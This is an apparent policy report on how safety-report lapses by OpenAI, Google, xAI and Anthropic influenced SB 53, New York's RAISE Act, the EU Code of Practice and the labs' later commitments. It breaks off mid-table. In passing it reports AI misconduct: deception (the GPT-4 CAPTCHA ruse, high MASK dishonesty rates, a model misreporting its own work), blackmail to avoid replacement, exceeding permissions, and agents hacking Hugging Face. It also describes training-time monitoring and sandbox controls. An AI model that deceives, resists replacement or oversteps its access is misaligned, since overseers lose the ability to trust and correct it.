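On 22 July 2024 five US senators, among them Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about "recent reports" on the company's safety and employment practices. The letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), footnotes five news articles, including a Washington Post article of 12 July about GPT-4o. In a separate letter about OpenAI's staff agreements, Senator Grassley's office said the article reported that the safety team had sped through tests meant to prevent catastrophic harm so that OpenAI could launch the model in May. By their own account, press coverage prompted these politicians to write.

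The senators asked 12 questions and wanted answers by 13 August. They asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release, whether the company would give its next major model to US government agencies for testing, and how it planned to meet its White House commitments. They supported the question about government testing by citing a Politico article on the UK's AI Safety Institute, apparently the one reporting that three developers had withheld their models.

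The senators' letter did not ask for the missing safety report on GPT-4o. OpenAI published the report on 8 August, five days before the senators' deadline. The letter may have sped up publication, but OpenAI had promised the report in May, so the timing does not prove the letter had an effect.

OpenAI had already replied to the senators on 31 July. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would keep its promise to use 20% of its computing resources for safety research over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He also said it would not enforce agreements that barred staff from criticising it. Former employees could rely on the assurance about those agreements, but the computing pledge is harder for outsiders to check because it had no specified end date. The senators had cited a Fortune article saying that OpenAI never fulfilled that pledge.

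On 8 August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI about whistleblowers and safety reviews. They wanted to know "whether federal intervention may be necessary", according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). No federal requirement to publish safety documents followed. According to Model Republic, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, and proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks.

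### How California's bill acquired its disclosure rules

California considered compulsory safety protocols before most of the lapses occurred. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a frontier model, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, when GPT-4o was the only one of the six disputed models on the market. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence and commissioned an expert report.

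Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the state Senate passed it on 28 May, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The bill already included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. The Senate voted before Wiener added his new provisions, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. On 9 July, three weeks after the experts' final report, he announced the duties to publish safety protocols and risk evaluations.

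The disclosure rules therefore entered the bill after that spring's lapses, which could have influenced them. The experts' report better explains the timing, because Wiener said he was acting on its recommendations. The experts had also published a draft in March, the month Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their work was well advanced before critics complained about that model.

### What Californian lawmakers gave as their reasons

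Wiener's office said in its announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the new rules would "codify voluntary agreements made by leading AI developers" and put the companies on a level playing field. It named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as having made such commitments and linked to the Seoul text. The office did not accuse them of breaking the Seoul commitments, and it credited several Californian developers with "industry-leading safety practices". The announcement came less than three months after Google published a thin model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on the day xAI released Grok 4 without a report.

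Wiener may have had tactical reasons to be polite. His bill required companies to do what they had already agreed to do, and he could expect less opposition if he presented it that way. Anthropic did support the bill. Accusing the companies would have fit poorly with that argument, so his silence does not prove that the lapses had no influence on him.

The experts' report appears in the legislative record mainly as evidence of danger. Wiener's office quoted its warning that companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps across threat categories". In its analysis of the bill for a hearing on 16 July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted a passage comparing AI companies with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. A missing safety report would have illustrated this argument about secrecy well, but the committee's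 explanation of the reporting rule does not mention one.

The committee came closest to citing the lapses in its September analysis, where it complained that model cards "vary widely in detail and depth depending on the developer". It worried that readers might wrongly conclude that some models were safer than others. The description fits Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the fuller one that replaced it, but it also fits many other reports, and the committee named no company.

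By contrast, the committee named reports that companies did publish. To show that AI systems could deceive people, it cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the model pretended to be a person with poor eyesight to get help with a test designed to block bots, and an experiment in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Because legislators can quote such findings, companies that published frankly may have given them more reason to act than companies that published nothing.

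The July version of the bill contained two clauses that closely match the spring disputes. One required developers to explain whether and how they excluded some models from their safety protocols, an issue OpenAI raised by excusing GPT-4.1. The other required them to disclose the time and extent of outside testers' access before release, which Google had refused to disclose for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These clauses are the best circumstantial evidence that the lapses affected the drafting. But the committee attributed the bill's approach to SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the experts' report, any of which could have suggested the clauses.

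The final version requires developers to disclose only the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and it omits the clause on excluded models. The September amendments also dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee said the changes addressed opponents' concerns, while Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The lapses may have strengthened the supporters' case, but not enough to protect these provisions.

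The committee also had many other harms in mind, listing deepfakes, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, propaganda, job losses and loss of human control. Some supporters may have cited late reports in their own letters or in debate, but neither the sponsor's case for the bill nor the committee's account of its origins names a lapse as a reason. SB 53 therefore does not meet the standard for showing that a lapse caused it. The promises had a clearer influence, since Wiener said he was writing them into law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise calls SB 53 an attempt to turn "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into accountability the state can enforce.

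### What SB 53 would have changed in the earlier cases

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that companies would define and publish their own safety protocols, "and then they will have to follow them". The law addresses most of the ways companies had fallen short, though it may not have been drafted for that purpose.

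| Lapse in 2024–2025 | SB 53's rule | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google published reports weeks after release | Publish a report before or at release | What to redact for security or trade secrets, with a justification |
| Google and Meta gave no results for tests of dangerous abilities | Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | How much detail to give |
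| OpenAI published no report on GPT-4.1 | Report on every new frontier model, defined by computing power | Whether to reveal how much computing power it used |
| OpenAI narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models without saying why | Publish and justify a material change to the framework within 30 days | Its initial judgement of what is material |
| xAI published its full framework late | Publish a framework, follow it and review it yearly | Most of the framework's content |

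Under SB 53, Google could no longer rely on the "experimental" label, because a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, and Google had opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to anyone. The July version of the bill exempted access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that exemption fits access for a testing contractor better than a release to hundreds of millions of users.

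The law is weaker on the quality of disclosures. The committee said that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them, so a developer with a vague framework has few commitments to break. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem in the voluntary frameworks. Some companies adapted their documents to the law before it took effect. xAI updated its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) two days before that date, and the document states that it complies with SB 53. It sets two clear limits, requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document.

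### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was still pending when Newsom signed SB 53 in September. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Its maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 article on Mondaq.

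*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. One of its 13 authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led California's expert group, so the report is not a neutral source on SB 53's influence, but the amendments support its claim. The lapses could have influenced New York's original bill directly, since the legislature was considering it while critics were complaining about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The dates alone cannot show whether the lapses did, and the search did not cover the debates in Albany.

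### The EU's Code of Practice

The evidence that the lapses shaped law is weakest for the European Union, because the legal duty came first. EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day that companies signed the Seoul commitments. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act also required the EU's AI Office to encourage codes of practice that would spell out how to comply. Independent experts published a first draft in November 2024, which already covered safety frameworks and reports on individual models. They published the final version on 10 July 2025.

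The late reports of spring 2025 may have affected the wording of the last drafts of the Code, but they cannot be the reason it covers frameworks and reports at all.

The Code's safety and security chapter mainly requires signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" to adopt a safety framework, apply it throughout the model's life, and send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before placing it on the market. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so it should cover more models. The Commission can also consider other evidence, such as the number of business users.

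OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Mistral AI signed the Code but had published no framework under the Seoul commitments by December 2025.

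The Code may do little for public access, though. Companies send their full frameworks and reports to the AI Office and promise to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore satisfy European regulators without giving outsiders the kind of report that critics had demanded from Google. California's law entitles everyone to read what companies disclose under it, though in less detail than the AI Office may receive.

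The Commission gained power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to reduce the model's risks, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. But companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, meaning those on the market before 2 August 2025. All six disputed releases are in this group, so the Commission could not yet use its new powers over Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4.

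### How large the penalties are

SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only California's attorney general can sue over these violations.

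In early 2026 Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, according to Model Republic, which makes it a convenient example.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $20 billion in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $600 million |

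A company of that size earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Even for the smallest company that the main duties cover, with $500 million in annual revenue, the fine is only 0.2% of that revenue. The attorney general could allege several violations at once, but it would take hundreds of fines to approach the European maximum.

A small fine may still matter because it would be an official finding that a company broke its word. Journalists and campaigners can't make such a finding, and business customers or a court in another case might take it more seriously than a critical article. Model Republic thinks the $1 million limit does little to deter companies. That is plainly right in purely financial terms, but nobody can say how much a finding would hurt a company until there has been one.

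### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). It was the first model the company treated as High risk for cybersecurity. Within days, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework and therefore SB 53.

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards for any model at the High level in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. The safeguards were meant to guard against a model acting on harmful aims of its own, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

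Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

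The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, thought the framework was unambiguous. Encode had sponsored SB 53 and wanted it enforced, but Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him, according to Model Republic. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, so this account comes from the accuser.

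A second weakness in OpenAI's explanation is that it published the narrower reading in the model's safety report, on the day of release. If this reading only clarified the framework, OpenAI may have complied. If it changed the framework, SB 53 allowed the change but required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and justify it within 30 days. OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by amending the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law required so little, letting a company choose its own plan and alter it when necessary.

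### Whether anyone has paid a penalty

A brief news search found no penalty under SB 53 or the EU's AI Act by December 2026 for a late, missing or breached safety document, though it could have missed one. Investigations would be even harder to find. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation into OpenAI.

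A second possible test of the law drew less attention. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the base model. Google told The Midas Project that the update ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, whose safety evaluations still applied, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean that users had it for seven days without a report. Google's account contradicts this, and outsiders do not know which model was running.

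Officials reacted more visibly to the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 than to the lapses. In a letter released by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), fifteen state attorneys general, not including California's, told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop certain cybersecurity tests. They relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, among others, and did not accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework.

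SB 53 did not cover the attack, a gap that Wiener called a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The amendments of September 2025 help explain the gap. The July version required developers to report a loss of control that caused death, injury, or financial or property damage, but the final version covers only death or bodily injury. The earlier wording might have covered an attack on another company's servers.

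In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past another organisation's security. That proposal closely matches the Hugging Face attack and is unrelated to late reports.

From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office must send lawmakers a yearly summary of the safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports, which can include claims that a company broke the disclosure rules. Both summaries will be anonymous, so the public will not learn from them which companies were involved.

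## What the companies changed afterwards

Between mid-2025 and late 2026, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all changed what they test, publish or promise, and some of the changes matched what critics had asked for. A change is clearly linked to criticism if the company gave the criticism as its reason. If the company gave no reason but addressed a specific complaint within a few months, the timing suggests a link. For all other changes, a link to criticism is unsupported.

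The new laws make timing less reliable as evidence that criticism led companies to change. The EU's rules have applied to newly released models since August 2025, and SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A company that began publishing reports on time in this period may have been preparing to obey them.

### Google's reports on Gemini 3

Google released Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview" on 18 November 2025, less than three months after the parliamentarians' letter. It had called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" when explaining why that model had no report, but this time the label did not delay the model card. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) referred readers to the card in the launch announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Google DeepMind said in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it was giving more essential information than in earlier cards.

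Google also published a separate report on severe risks that month, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to the report, the model reached no critical capability level but again passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The model solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges in one set and none of 13 in a newer set.

Unlike the cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the report includes findings from outside testers. Those who examined chemical and biological risks found that the model could save time for people with technical training but gave others little help and sometimes hindered them. Those who examined radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four levels.

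In the Gemini 3 Pro launch announcement, Google said UK AISI had received early access and named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors. It had named the same four testers to TIME for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google published some of the testers' findings in the severe-risk report but attributed them to unnamed "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell which tester found what. Mowshowitz was disappointed that the report did not name the testers, and pointed out that publicly known testers could at least confirm the basic facts.

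A change to Google's framework in September 2025 also affected the results. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had passed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did better on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, but did not pass the new framework's threshold. Google said the new version was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" because it is based on how much harm a model would add rather than mainly on what it can do. That aim is sensible and Google disclosed the change, but a more capable model can now look safer than its predecessor partly because the criteria changed.

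Google did not credit its critics for these changes. The EU's Code of Practice explains the prompt reports better than the criticism does, although the timing suggests a link. Google had signed the Code, which normally requires a report before a model goes on the market, and the severe-risk report uses the Code's language, such as "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes". The Code is a weaker explanation for Google's decision to name its testers publicly, since companies send most of their information under the Code to the AI Office in private. The letter had asked Google to name them, so this is the change the letter is most likely to have influenced.

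### UK AISI's access to Google's models

Google gave UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, restoring a practice it had broken with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The parliamentarian who asked about other companies in January 2026 assumed that Google had given this access, and Narayan did not dispute this when he refused to discuss the other companies.

By then Google DeepMind and the UK government had announced a partnership. In a written answer of 2 February, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government whip in the House of Lords, said Google DeepMind would give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, and that the two would do joint research and exchange information on what the models could do. She did not say whether "priority" meant access before release, or how long the institute would have for its tests. The arrangement was voluntary, and she mentioned no duty to publish results.

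The link between the partnership and the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute is unsupported. Baroness Lloyd was answering a question about AI in public services, and neither she nor the questioner mentioned that model.

### The dispute over Deep Think

Three months after the Gemini 3 launch, critics accused Google of releasing another model without a safety report. The accusation concerned Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several hypotheses at once before it answers. Google had held Deep Think back in November 2025 for extra safety evaluations, then opened it to Ultra subscribers 16 days after the main launch. On 12 February 2026 Google announced a "major upgrade" to the mode, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets ‘major upgrade’ aimed at practical applications* (2026), but published no new safety report.

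Google's rule is to carry out a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project argued that the upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think qualified because it scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, far above the base model. A fairer comparison is with the first version of Deep Think, which scored 45.1% in December (Doshi, 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*), but that is still a gain of almost 40 points in ten weeks. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, rose from 41.0% to 48.4%, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*.

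A high score on a reasoning test does not show that the upgrade was unsafe, because the test does not measure danger. Google's rule requires an assessment but not its publication, so Google may have followed the rule if it ran the additional safety evaluations it later mentioned to The Midas Project.

Google had also relied on its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, but its own severe-risk report gives reason to doubt that these were enough. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first to pass the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro had not passed. For a time, Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level. A model can therefore be more dangerous in Deep Think mode than in its ordinary form.

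The Midas Project inferred that the upgrade was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which later got its own model card. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, gives this some support by calling the upgraded Deep Think the "technical foundation" for the new model, but a reporter could also use that phrase for two products that merely share techniques. Even if the inference is right, the seven-day wait for a report was shorter than the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In both disputes, Google argued that the release did not need its own report at that stage.

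### OpenAI's reports and its legal framework

In May 2025, a month after declining to write a report on GPT-4.1, OpenAI opened a public page of safety test results. The timing suggests that it was responding to criticism. The page still provides less than OpenAI promises for major releases in its Preparedness Framework, where it also commits to giving its reasons for releasing the model.

OpenAI published reports on later models built for coding, the skill in which GPT-4.1 had stood out. *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* reports that the model was very capable at cybersecurity but below the High level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI treated it as High for biology and applied the matching safeguards. The company published its report on GPT-5.3-Codex on release day, and the dispute over that model concerned the missing safeguards. OpenAI did not claim that either model was too specialised to need a report,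 but by then the Code covered new models, and SB 53 also covered GPT-5.3-Codex.

On 28 May 2026, less than four months after The Midas Project accused it of breaking SB 53, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets SB 53 and the EU's Code. The document is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI said remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices beyond what the law required.

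OpenAI gave no sign that the allegation had prompted the new document, so only the timing suggests a link. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex depended on treating a breach of the Preparedness Framework as a breach of the law. In a similar dispute, OpenAI could now argue that its legal promises are in the newer document rather than the framework.

### The clause on rivals

OpenAI is not known to have used the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The clause requires OpenAI to announce any such adjustment, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it has not used the clause. It is weaker evidence that rivals' conduct had no influence on OpenAI's safeguards, because OpenAI can consider rivals' models when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it does not have to announce that.

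OpenAI could have dropped the clause in August 2026, when it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during both training and deployment, but it did not mention the clause.

### Why OpenAI tightened its safeguards in 2026

OpenAI attributed the August changes to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. It said both had "added urgency" to work on its safeguards.

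It had paused one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful behaviour, which can also teach it to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI also required:

- stronger isolation of the environments in which models run code, including from the internet;
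- automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools;
- an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning, after which staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. These commitments are more concrete than most in the 2025 framework, and they require the company to spend money and time.

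OpenAI was careful about how far it attributed the safeguards to the Hugging Face attack. It told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented them as part of a broader tightening of standards. The attack may have sped up work OpenAI had already planned, which would fit both accounts.

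No such link exists to the critics of 2025. A more recent criticism came closer to the decision. In July, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin and Tyler Johnston, who both thought the model involved in the attack had reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. On 7 August, 13 days after the article, it determined that Astra might be Critical, but said Astra had not taken part in the attack. OpenAI's own tests of Astra are enough to explain that determination.

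In 2025 OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its conduct in August broadly fits that promise. It allowed Astra work that met the strictest security requirements to continue and kept a significant number of other Astra runs on hold.

OpenAI went further in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman described the cancellation on television as a normal product decision. OpenAI based the decision on internal tests, and a dishonest model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the cancellation does not show that outside criticism had any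 effect.

The written rules took longer to change than the practice. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify structured safety arguments for its training runs. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from training to internal use and then to public release. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases.

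It is less clear who inside OpenAI would apply the rules. The Financial Times reported that it had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and split the team's work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

### How xAI broke its own limit

xAI's full framework and its report on Grok 4, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), both bear the date 20 August 2025. Fortune had written about the missing report five weeks earlier. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) had also asked xAI to strengthen its draft framework and to publish test results in its next model cards. The timing suggests that criticism had some effect, though xAI gave no reason and was already three months past its own deadline for the framework.

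xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) set a numerical limit on dishonesty, measured with a test called MASK. Testers ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then pressure it to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. xAI promised to deploy a system only if this rate was "less than 1 out of 2". This limit is lax, since a model can meet it while lying on nearly half the questions.

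Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI argued that the result did not pose serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But in the same card, xAI said that people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot, and gave this as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. The framework also has no exemption for coding models.

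xAI suggested that its safety training might have caused the high score, because it taught the model to answer any request without a clear intent to do something prohibited. A model trained this way might well agree to lie when told to. This is a plausible explanation of the score, but it does not explain why xAI could release the model despite its own limit.

A better argument is that the model was less capable than Grok 4 on every dangerous skill xAI measured. For example, it solved 22.5% of the challenges in CyBench, a hacking test. xAI had written in its framework that many scenarios for losing control of an AI system depend on the system having such skills, so a dishonest but weak model may be less dangerous than a more honest and capable one. However, xAI had made the dishonesty limit a separate condition for release and had not said that a model could exceed it if it was weak elsewhere.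 A coding agent also has more ways to do damage than a chatbot because it can edit files and run programs.

The card does not mention the limit. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI never directly acknowledged the violation. The Information reported the violation that autumn. xAI could easily have avoided the story by amending the framework to exclude coding models and explaining why.

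The next models scored just inside the limit. Grok 4 Fast had a dishonesty rate of 47%, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, and Grok 4.1 Thinking had a rate of 49%, which Model Republic apparently mislabels an "honesty rate". Scores this close may mean that xAI worked on its models until they passed, which is the purpose of a limit, or that it adjusted them to the test without making them more honest elsewhere. Grok 4 Fast's rate was 63% without step-by-step reasoning, so the same model could pass or fail depending on how xAI ran it.

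xAI kept the dishonesty limit when it updated its framework in December 2025, but it is absent from the version of 30 June 2026. So is the limit on answers to restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Instead, xAI promises to proceed only if it determines that the "systemic risks" from a model are acceptable, a term from the EU's Code. The new version is broader. It names harmful manipulation as one of four main areas of risk, and it provides for a full risk assessment at least once a year and monitoring after release. But outsiders can't check it as they could check the old limit. Under the new wording xAI could have judged Grok Code Fast 1 acceptable and broken no stated rule.

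xAI's model cards have become longer. The card for Grok Code Fast 1 was six pages, while the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published by July 2026, has more than 20 and covers jailbreaks, child safety and self-harm. It uses a test called "MASK-Rectified", so its scores on that test may not be comparable with those of earlier models. xAI did not attribute the longer cards or the removal of the limits to criticism.

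### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic had drawn less criticism than the other three companies in 2025, and it supported SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise of the voluntary period, that Anthropic would pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Model Republic, the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic thus kept its detailed promises in a policy that the law did not enforce and gave the state a vaguer one. OpenAI split its commitments in a similar way five months later. Model Republic favours stricter rules, but its criticism fits the companies' incentives, because adding promises to the legal document only gives the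 attorney general more to enforce.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME in its defence that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original policy, also defended the change. He thought the commitment gave staff a strong incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not believe that this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

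His argument is worth taking seriously, because the same people ran the tests and stood to lose from the results. But instead of removing the promise, Anthropic could have let independent evaluators decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. That would have reduced the incentive to skew the results and kept the consequence for crossing the threshold.

Kaplan's argument is harder to answer, and critics accept part of it. Model Republic concluded that the policy had failed because it "applied to Anthropic alone". SB 53 could not have fixed this, since it makes each company follow its own framework, and a strict filing by Anthropic would not have bound its rivals. A standard shared by the leading companies might fix the problem. According to Mowshowitz, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body by early 2027.

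The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the new policy as part of a trend in which companies weakened their commitments as their profit incentives grew. It said that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now had a robust commitment against releasing a model it judged highly dangerous. The center's director advises xAI, which competes with all three, but a panel convened by the Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. The panel said that the three companies and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and accused them of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

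### Whether anyone reacted to the dropped pledge

Anthropic's decision is a useful test of whether the muted response of 2025 would last, because a public backlash over a loosened safety document seemed more likely against Anthropic than against any other company. The promise was easier to understand than a late model card, the company was known for safety, and its own executives confirmed the change.

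TIME brought the change to a general audience, but Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude drew more attention in the same weeks.

Anthropic did not visibly lose customers. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than a million new users had recently been joining Claude each day, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Many of the new users were probably responding to that dispute, and their arrival could have hidden any customers who left over the pledge. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $20 billion a year, but one figure is not enough to tell whether the policy change slowed its growth.

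These new users apparently rewarded Anthropic for a visible refusal while it was withdrawing a less visible promise. That fits the pattern of 2025, when people reacted to what they could see a company do rather than to its documents. The new users may not have known about the pledge, so their response isn't evidence that they didn't care about it.

Even specialist critics did little damage to Anthropic's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, though only a C+, and ranked it first in five of six categories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade, despite its longer model cards.

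### Which demands the companies had met by late 2026

The companies met some of the requests made in 2025, but usually only in part. None said it had done so because of the criticism. "Timing" in the last column therefore means only that the change came after the criticism, and a dash means there was no relevant change.

| Company | Demand or objection in 2025 | Position by late 2026 | Evidence of a link |
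|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Parliamentarians: treat any publicly accessible model as deployed | No public definition, but the Gemini 3 Pro preview had a card on launch day | Timing, though the EU's Code explains it better |
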